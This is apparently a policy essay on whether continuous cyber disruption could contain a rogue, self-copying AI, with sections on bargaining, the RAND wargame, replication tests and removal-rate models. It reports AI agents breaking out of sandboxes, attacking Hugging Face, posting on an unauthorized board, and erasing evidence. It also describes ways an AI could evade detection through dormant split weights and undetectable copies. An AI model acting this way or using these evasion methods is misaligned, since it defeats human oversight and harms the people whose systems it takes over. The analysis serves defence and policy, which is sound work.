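The assumption of constant contact in one way fits a rogue AI better than it fits a state. American teams have to break into China's own networks, but a rogue AI would run on other people's machines, and many of the owners would gladly help remove it. It might also depend on companies that run advanced models for paying customers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) argues that traffic to these companies is the most reliable place to look for an AI outside human control, because a small number of cloud providers handle most of the advanced reasoning. If an escaped AI rented its computing this way, a provider could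 stop the copies that relied on an account by closing it.

Copies that run entirely on local machines would be much harder to find. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave. They rate the chance of spotting unexpected replication across infrastructure as low for outside observers but high for someone with a regulator's access to company data. Activity at an inhuman pace is a poor clue because it is easy to imitate. They put more trust in mismatches, such as the skill of a state intelligence service applied to a trivial goal. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed real-world case to test any of this on.

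A dormant copy would leave even less to find, and a team would have no activity to disrupt until the copy restarted. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the authorities have relaxed their emergency measures, it reassembles the AI and restarts it.

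Human hackers hide too, as Volt Typhoon does, but their hidden access tends to disappear when someone replaces a router or updates its software. An AI's stored weights remain usable as long as the disks last, so it loses little by waiting, except that it falls behind newer systems. Although a copy has to become active before it can do harm, Cyber Command would have trouble telling whether a quiet year meant that it had nearly won or that the remaining copies were dormant.

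Keeping the initiative would also be harder. AFCEA quotes Harknett as saying that security comes from being "active and anticipatory", which assumes that defenders can work at something like the attacker's speed. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out that a shortage of skilled people has always limited hacking. Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out. An autonomous agent could largely escape that limit by running many instances at once, while Cyber Command is short of staff and keeps people involved in its operations. The technical options that RAND, an American research organization, has examined include a "hunter-killer" AI that would track down the rogue one. Gruetzemacher thinks such an AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

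Rogue AIs may also be able to anticipate what defenders will do. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI systems on published accounts of how defenders detect malicious behavior, which they compare to handing an adversary the war plans. But defenders would probably have better models and far more computing power, since an escaped AI has to steal or rent its hardware while hiding. Whichever side automated more of its work might then hold the initiative, and governments have reasons to automate slowly.

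### What could anyone threaten?

Persistence theorists doubt that deterrence stops everyday intrusions, but they rely on it to keep rivals from doing anything worse. Deterrence might not restrain a rogue AI. Generous and colleagues argue that once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and even armed force may lose their effect.

A rogue AI that cared only about having one surviving copy would have little reason to fear the most obvious threat, which is destruction. If its network had 100 copies and defenders had a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.003% (0.9^100). Even at 99% per copy, it would be only 37%. An AI that wanted many copies, or was in the middle of a project that needed a lot of computing, would have more to lose.

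Deterrence by denial may be more promising. Gruetzemacher thinks that resilient infrastructure and credible containment plans could discourage an AI from trying to seize control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. But according to the same paper, an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may still take a large risk, because it would lose the opportunity by waiting.

### Whether a bargain could hold

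Another possibility is to offer the AI something. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war, which begins from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100, a fight would cost each side 5, and both agree that humans have a 90% chance of winning. Humans can expect 90 − 5 = 85 from fighting, and the AI can expect 10 − 5 = 5. Any division that gives humans between 85 and 95 is better for both than a fight. (The numbers are invented.)

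Goldstein gives reasons to think such a deal would be unusually difficult with an AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 30%, it will hold out for at least 25, while humans will concede no more than 15. Power may also shift quickly. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 50% in a year, it can then demand at least 45, leaving humans no more than 55. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an expected 85. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related result. In its model, humans call a halt when the AI's later independence and bargaining power would be greatest, and both sides lose as a result. A credible promise would avoid the loss, but the two sides would also have to bargain over its terms.

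Several people have nevertheless suggested deals with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the simplest version, a prompt that offers money or computing time in return for something verifiable. Experts disagree about what else should count as a deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals more promising with early, weaker systems than with powerful ones. A powerful AI whose ambitions grow with the resources available might ignore any ordinary offer and try to take over, and it would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep their promises.

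The *Model Amnesty Project* proposes an amnesty for an AI that has already become independent. Humans would let it continue to exist if it obeyed the law, which would bar it from getting money or computing power through theft, fraud or hacking. To qualify, it would need physical possession of its own code and the ability to maintain itself. The main benefit is that authorities would learn early that such an AI existed. But one copy could accept the amnesty while others stayed hidden, and a standing offer might make escape more attractive to the next AI.

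Any bargain would also conflict with persistent engagement as Cyber Command practices it. A government can't credibly promise to leave a law-abiding AI alone while its own cyber teams delete every copy they find. To make that promise credible, it would have to tell registered copies from the rest and consistently spare them. States have similar arrangements for each other's diplomats and spies, but they took centuries to work out the rules.

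### Who could keep a limit?

Agreed competition requires rivals who want to avoid war and can control their own forces. *When AI Runs the Operations* attributes the rarity of serious escalation partly to human operators, who calibrate their actions and can pause or abort them. Limits on conflict also need what Goldstein calls focal points, similarities between the two sides that each expects the other to respect. For example, armies can spare each other's cities or stop at a border. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there may be nothing humans can visibly spare in return for its restraint.

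How serious this problem is depends on what kind of AI has escaped. A single coordinated AI could at least notice a pattern in how defenders respond. If stealing a little computing power brought the usual disruption, but attacking a hospital brought a worldwide shutdown of data centers, it might learn to leave hospitals alone. That would resemble the tacit bargaining that Fischerkeller and Harknett describe. But an AI that was waiting until it could survive the shutdown would also leave hospitals alone, and a coordinated AI is the kind most able to use that time to prepare.

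Nobody could enforce a limit across many uncoordinated copies. One copy's restraint would not bind the others, and it might put that copy at a disadvantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a precise condition for this problem. In its model, some AIs leave humans a share x of their resources, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The misaligned variants spread if σq is less than x, because the share they expect to lose to monitors is then smaller than the share the other AIs give up.

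If cooperative AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half the cheats and take 80% of their resources, the expected penalty is 40%. That exceeds the 20% gained by cheating, so the cheats die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, fewer of them do their job as cheating spreads. Once more than half the population cheats, the expected penalty falls below 20% and the cheats take over. An agreement with a swarm would therefore need outside enforcement, and governments that could enforce it that well might not need the agreement. Governments could still disrupt the swarm without one, which would be more like fighting botnets than managing a rivalry with Russia.

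The motives may also be unknown. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a group of OpenAI models, including an internal prototype, broke into the systems of outside companies. OpenAI had tried to confine the models to a sandbox, but they exploited numerous zero-days in pursuit of a narrow evaluation task. A victim who saw only the intrusion might reasonably have suspected a spy service, but signals designed to restrain one would have been irrelevant.

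This problem affects more than agreed competition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that security frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators will work poorly against autonomous systems. Defenders could still operate without knowing an AI's goals, but knowing them would help officials decide which systems to protect first and whether to make the AI an offer.

### Living with the remaining copies

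Cyber Command expects no final victory partly because its main opponents are governments. The United States can't remove China, so it has to manage the rivalry. A rogue AI has no comparable permanence or right to exist, and people might be able to eradicate it. Adopting a doctrine of suppression could lead officials to give up on eradication too soon.

Gruetzemacher argues that the AI must be gone before emergency measures end, because otherwise the danger would return to nearly its earlier level. The most certain methods are to keep networks disconnected indefinitely or to replace the infrastructure. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was already close to existential. The most severe response, an emergency shutdown of power and production, would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. A few hundred hidden copies of the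 AI stealing computing time might seem tolerable by comparison.

Rogue AI networks that survived disruption would be tolerable only if they stayed weak, but they could acquire newer models or learn from each failed attempt. Disruption might also leave behind the copies that hide best, since teams would remove the careless ones first, much as Healey thinks pressure has driven out the weakest human hackers. A state rival also improves, but it has trade, alliances and a population to protect, which give it reasons to hold back that an AI might lack.

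Eradication and suppression begin with the same work, because teams have to find and remove copies either way. An AI that spends its resources on hiding also has less for improving itself. Whether suppression is enough depends on how fast copies spread compared with how fast defenders remove them. But officials would need to decide in advance when to stop tolerating surviving copies. They could agree, for instance, to attempt full eradication if those copies began running a more capable model than the one that escaped. The doctrine's lack of criteria for failure is more dangerous with rogue AI, because eradication might no longer be possible if a government recognized failure late.

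### Escalation between the states that host copies

A rogue AI might retaliate when Cyber Command attacks it, but the more familiar danger comes from other governments. If copies were running in a data center in Shanghai, an American team removing them without permission would have to break in, map the network and delete files, the same steps it would take to prepare an attack. Chinese engineers might discover the intrusion before they discovered the AI. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that dealing with an AI spread across many countries would require either coordination or unilateral violations of sovereignty. States already disagree about when such intrusions are lawful.

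Suspicion would be worse if the AI had started as a weapon. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that people concerned about AI risk have paid too little attention to losing control of military cyber agents. A government whose agent escaped might deny owning it. Its rivals might think the escape was a cover story for an attack and see any offer to help clean up as part of it.

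Governments would at least share an interest in removing the AI, which they seldom do when one is spying on the other. China is unlikely to invite an American team to search its networks, but the team wouldn't need access. Cyber Command already publishes samples of the malware it finds, and it could publish traces of the AI in the same way. The Chinese government could then remove the AI from its own servers, provided it believed the evidence.

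### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) shows how much would depend on identifying the attacker. It reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each two-hour run had two turns.

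In the first turn, a cyberattack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

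The 50 participants were mostly analysts, but 17 were current or former government officials:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation. But participants found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including hardening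 critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

Smith and colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities that participants wanted:

- a way to shut down particular robots, vehicles and other connected machines, in coordination with the companies that make and run them
- rapid analysis of an unfamiliar AI, including where it came from and whether its attack was an accident
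- options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis
- means of counterattacking the AI
- communications that the AI had not compromised
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance

Participants also identified five areas that lacked plans: messages to the public, rapid diplomacy, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing AI research during a cyberattack, and rules of engagement for a new kind of opponent. They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

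Much of this would take months or years to build, which supports having a standing organization of some kind, but gives weaker support to persistent engagement in particular. Several items concern recovery and diplomacy, which Cyber Command doesn't run, and participants wanted deterrence for use against states, not the AI. The exercise also couldn't test early disruption, because the AI had already spread worldwide by the time anyone identified it. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. All the roles were American, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would react to an American team on its servers.

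The request for rules of engagement points to a gap in the doctrine's legal basis. The 2018 law on disrupting foreign campaigns covers only four named countries. The presidential memorandum of August 2026 on private cyber operations covers foreign criminal groups, and *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that the memorandum presumes a group is independent of any government unless intelligence agencies show otherwise. Neither clearly covers a rogue AI network with no human members. Other authorities might, but unless officials settle the question beforehand, their lawyers will have to do so while the AI's copies are spreading.

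## Could continuous disruption hold down an AI population that copies itself?

Holding down a rogue AI network means removing copies nearly as fast as it makes them. Nobody has measured either rate outside a laboratory, because nobody has yet found such a network. Tests of AI models give some idea of how fast one might grow, and a simple calculation shows how much disruption would keep it small.

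### What AI models have done in tests

In early 2025, AI models could do many but not all parts of self-replication. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, divided the job into 20 families of tasks. With ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the families. The models could rent computing power, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that providers run on new customers. They also had trouble keeping access to the computers they obtained, according to a fuller account from the institute. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

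*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that some AI systems could already copy themselves from start to finish. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues gave the AI access to the machine it would copy itself onto.

A year later, AI models could also break into the machine first, at least if it was an easy target. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to break into a second computer and set up a working AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. These figures exclude attempts that the model refused, which were more than half of GPT-5.4's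 attempts.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed another developer's model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The best of these succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one run, three generations of copies spread across machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

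Each target had a single simple flaw and none of the defenses a real company would have, and the researchers told the agents where the flaw was. On the open internet, an AI would first have to find machines that it could both break into and run on. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, because few internet-facing servers have suitable chips.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a whole network instead of a chain of single targets. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Theirs used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack on each machine. It ran the model on computers it had captured, so no AI company could have cut it off, and it had no central machine controlling the rest. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 of them,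 or 62%, and reached as many as seven generations. The researchers had given the network common security flaws for the worm to find, so the result shows that such a worm can spread but doesn't establish how fast it would spread elsewhere.

### Escapes so far

Nobody had publicly documented a self-sustaining population of AI copies by early December 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and broken out of their developers' confinement, but that full escape was still hypothetical as of October.

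The largest known incident fell short of full escape. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. But an agent can send commands across the internet while its model stays on the company's servers, where the company can switch it off. In the online discussion *But have the weights left the server*, one contributor argues that copying the weights out is much harder than leaving a test environment, partly because outgoing data is limited.

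Some people expect this to change soon. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Skeptics reply that the agents in these incidents were pursuing goals that humans had set. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, blamed extremely lax security in the test environments.

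The skeptics' point matters for predicting whether an AI will try to spread. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts to spread in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Motive matters much less once copies are spreading, because a worm that a criminal releases on purpose would be just as hard to remove.

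### How much removal would be enough

Ecologists have a standard equation for a population that grows in a limited space while somebody removes part of it. Fisheries scientists use it to work out how much fishing a stock can stand. Applied to AI copies, it is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real numbers:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

The left side is the change in the number of copies, N, per day. The growth rate, r, is how fast the population grows when it is small and nobody interferes. K is the number of copies the available computers can support, and growth slows as N approaches it because free machines become scarce. The removal rate, h, is the share of copies defenders eliminate per day.

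The population stops changing when growth equals removal, which happens at N = K(1 − h/r). If h is greater than r, removal outpaces growth at every size and the population dies out.

Suppose the available computers can support 10,000 copies, and a small population doubles every 20 days. The growth rate is then ln(2)/20, or about 0.0347 per day.

| Removal rate per day | Copies left in the long run | Copies removed each day at that level |
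|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 7,115 | 71 |
| 2% | 4,230 | 85 |
| 3% | 1,340 | 40 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 |

Removing 3% of the copies a day is less work in the long run than removing 2%, if defenders can sustain it for long enough, because there are far fewer copies to remove. A government that makes a moderate effort may do the most work of all and still have thousands of copies left.

Even a successful effort can take years. Removing 4% of copies a day only slightly outpaces growth, so a population of 10,000 would take about 3.7 years to fall to a single copy. At 8%, it would take a little over six months. An official who looked at the figures after a year at 4% might wrongly conclude that the population had settled at a tolerable level.

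The equation also supports continuous disruption. If defenders hold the population at 1,340 and then stop, it returns to 5,000 in about 54 days. A single operation that destroys 90% of a full population delays regrowth only slightly longer, since the survivors grow from 1,000 to 5,000 in 63 days. The booter websites recovered from the FBI's seizures on a similar timescale.

### What the answer depends on

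The doubling time of 20 days is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Guan's worm went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average. To wipe out a population growing that fast, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 2.3 days.

Companies take longer than that to find human intruders. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days. If defenders removed half of all copies within 10 days of their arrival, a population that took longer than 10 days to double would die out. One that grew as fast as Guan's worm would settle at about 84% of the machines it could occupy. The true median may be longer than 10 days, because the figure can only include intrusions that somebody found.

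On the other hand, growth on the internet could be much slower than in the laboratory. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests by Air and colleagues, but that speed matters little if a copy spends a month looking for its next machine.

Defenders also have to find the copies. If they can find only 70% of them at any time, a daily removal rate of 4% takes out only 2.8% of the whole population, and about 1,920 copies remain, compared with none if defenders could find every copy. To eradicate the population, they would have to remove almost 5% of the findable copies each day.

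That calculation assumes that every copy becomes visible sooner or later. If 30% of new copies were permanently undetectable and kept spreading, they would eventually fill all 10,000 places, however quickly defenders removed the others. An AI that learned to hide would therefore be harder to contain than one that learned to copy itself somewhat faster.

Early accounts of the July incident mentioned one or two attackers, not 700, even though the agents belonged to a known company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that researchers later traced the company's agents to at least 12 more websites. Assuming that defenders can see 70% of a network that nobody owns may be optimistic.

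The equation also assumes that defenders remove a constant share of the copies. Teams with limited staff may instead remove a constant number each day, which makes early action much more important. In the example, the population grows fastest at 5,000 copies, adding about 87 a day. Teams that could remove more than 87 a day would eliminate a population of any size. If they could remove only 60, they would eliminate a population that started below about 2,230, but a larger one would settle at about 7,770. Teams that could eliminate the population if they started now might therefore fail if they started a few months later.

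Cyber Command's 22 or so missions a day can't be compared directly with 60 or 87 copies. Closing one account at a cloud provider could shut down hundreds of copies, while a team might need weeks to shut down one on a server in an uncooperative country.

K will not stay constant either. Air and colleagues expect it to grow as capable models shrink and more machines get suitable chips. An escaped AI might also trade ability for numbers. The most capable models may need specialized equipment that few places have. A weaker model could run on many more machines but would break into fewer of them.

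### Protecting computers instead of chasing copies

The long-run number of copies depends on the ratio of the removal rate (h) to the growth rate (r), so halving the growth rate has the same effect as doubling the removal rate. At 2% removal, either change reduces the long-run population from 4,230 copies to zero. At 3% removal, the population dies out if it takes 24 days to double instead of 20.

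Halving K halves the number of copies left, from 4,230 to 2,115 at 2% removal. Lowering K can't eliminate the population by itself, because some usable machines remain. But the measures that lower K usually lower r too, because each well-protected server is one fewer machine that copies can spread to and run on.

Protection has a large practical advantage over removal because nobody has to find the AI first. A secured server resists hidden copies as well as visible ones, without further missions. Owners can secure their machines without entering anyone else's network, which avoids most arguments over sovereignty. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defenses able to stop a hostile AI would also work against a criminal or a government using one. That makes the spending easier to justify while a rogue network remains hypothetical.

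But patching will achieve less against an AI than against an ordinary worm. WannaCry relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching them could stop its spread, whereas Guan's worm looked for another way in when one failed. It also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training ended. Organizations that take months to install updates would be exposed for most of that time.

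Guan and colleagues therefore suggest using network isolation more widely and adapting their own system to find and fix vulnerabilities. Protecting the machines that can run an AI model should help most, since the worm's copies on weaker devices depended on those machines for their reasoning. Cloud companies could similarly protect rented computing by checking customers' identities more carefully. Identity checks stopped many attempts in the 2025 tests.

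Removal is still necessary, because securing other machines doesn't remove an AI from a machine it already runs on. But if officials have another billion dollars to spend and can find only some of the copies, securing the most likely targets may reduce the population more than hiring search teams would.

### Pulses, shutdowns and hunter AI

If early disruption failed, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes the AI is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

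The most destructive is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploded in space creates a surge that can damage electronics on the ground. In the terms of the equation, it would destroy copies and lower K at the same time. Vermeer thinks it would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulse would do enough damage to the computers the AI relied on.
- The United States had enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
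- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

The first is doubtful because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's strength by about 90%, and the large data centers that would be the main targets may have similar protection. Strong pulses also cover fairly small areas. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the data centers, and people depend on the grid at least as much as the AI does.

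The aim of an internet shutdown would instead be to bring r close to zero by stopping copies from moving or coordinating. Vermeer considers attacking the system that routes traffic between networks, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and the physical hubs where networks meet. To stop the routing, the US government would have to control nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably abroad. The directory would be easier to shut down because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are American and the rest are in allied countries, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting all of the more than 1,000 physical hubs and hundreds of undersea cables is probably impossible, although disabling the 10 or 20 busiest hubs and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic.

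Even a perfect shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, because the copies would still be on their machines, and some could keep running. People would have to remove them by other means and organize the work without the internet. As a rough estimate from the equation, if growth stopped completely and defenders removed 4% of the remaining copies each day, they would need about 230 days to get from 10,000 copies down to one. Few societies could stay offline that long. Ortutay recalls that a single faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and it affected only part of the network. If the internet came back early, the remaining copies could start spreading again.

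Vermeer's last option is to release other AI tools. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, which would lower K. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies, which would raise h. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the pulse or the shutdown, but highly speculative. Digital vermin should ideally have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter/killer AI would have more computing power than its target, but the controls that kept it obedient might make it too weak to win.

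Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, starting with AI tools, then using a shutdown to limit the AI's movement, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. But Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that countries should plan their cooperation before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Many players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also doubted that a response would work if it began only after the AI had spread worldwide.

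These findings don't show that continuous disruption would fail against a smaller or weaker network. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data center, which are closer to what a standing force would use. The paper does show that a government would have few options left if it let the population grow.

### Fighting at machine speed

An AI may carry out attacks faster than the people who run Cyber Command's missions can work. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, a model became the first to take over one of the institute's small, weakly defended networks. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over Zero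 Energy without human help in every run they completed.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| AI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. At 15 hours per network, an attacker could finish long before the typical company noticed. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against defenders who fight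 back, as persistent engagement proposes.

It may also overstate how well a rogue network would perform in the near future. The two models belong to OpenAI, so an AI would have to copy their weights out of the company's systems before it could spread them. The earliest networks would probably run weaker open-weight models, although these have been improving quickly.

The same ability could help defenders. A company that paid the median price could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of its network every week for under $9,000 a year, not counting the cost of fixing what it found. This would let defenders hold the initiative without entering anyone else's systems. It would lower r and wouldn't depend on how many people Cyber Command could recruit.

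The American military has begun to give AI agents some of its defensive work. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command, which supplies part of Cyber Command's force, set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about a dozen people, to build them. By October it had planned a complete Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents train in an isolated environment before the Army gradually lets them into its own network. A separate effort, Project Griffin, aims to build a larger set of defensive agents, and the Army had narrowed more than 100 industry submissions to two companies.

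Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that none of the agents had yet strayed, and he credited tight limits on what they may do. A human operator checks each agent's work and retrains the agent before the pair moves on to the next task. This is prudent, but it means the agents can't yet work much faster than the people checking them. Eubank plans to loosen the limits step by step as the agents learn.

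Their record on the Army's network is also only a partial guide to hunting a rogue AI. The Army owns those machines, knows what should be on them, and can restore one that an agent damages. It would have none of these advantages on a stranger's server abroad.

### When the defender's AI makes mistakes

Limits like Eubank's exist for good reason. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had found agents in its own tests engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased the evidence. One expert told Fortune that such agents shouldn't be called rogue, because in a related case they had done exactly what people told them to do. That distinction would be little comfort to a commander whose agent, ordered to delete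 every copy of an AI, broke into a hospital's servers to do it.

Defensive software can also do widespread damage because it runs on so many machines. The faulty update of 2024 came from a cybersecurity company. An AI with permission to delete programs on millions of machines could cause a similar failure with one wrong rule. If the AI could also spread by itself, the failure could reach machines whose owners had never installed it.

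Misidentification would get worse as the defenders succeeded. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and servers running AI are routine, so a rogue copy can look much like ordinary business. Suppose that a million servers run AI legitimately. A defensive agent catches 90% of rogue copies but also wrongly flags one legitimate server in a thousand. When there are 1,340 rogue copies, it flags about 1,200 of them along with 1,000 innocent servers. When only 100 copies are left, it flags 90 of them and still 1,000 innocent servers, so more than nine in ten of its deletions would be mistakes. (These error rates are invented.)

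Human analysts could check the flags first. At half an hour each, the last 1,090 would take about 545 hours. Analysts could manage that once, but not every hour, so defenders would have to choose between checking carefully and searching often. They could let agents act alone where a mistake is easy to undo, such as by pausing a suspicious program on a network whose owner has agreed, and keep people in charge of deletions and of any action in another country. Defenders would then be slowest to remove the copies that are hardest to reach.
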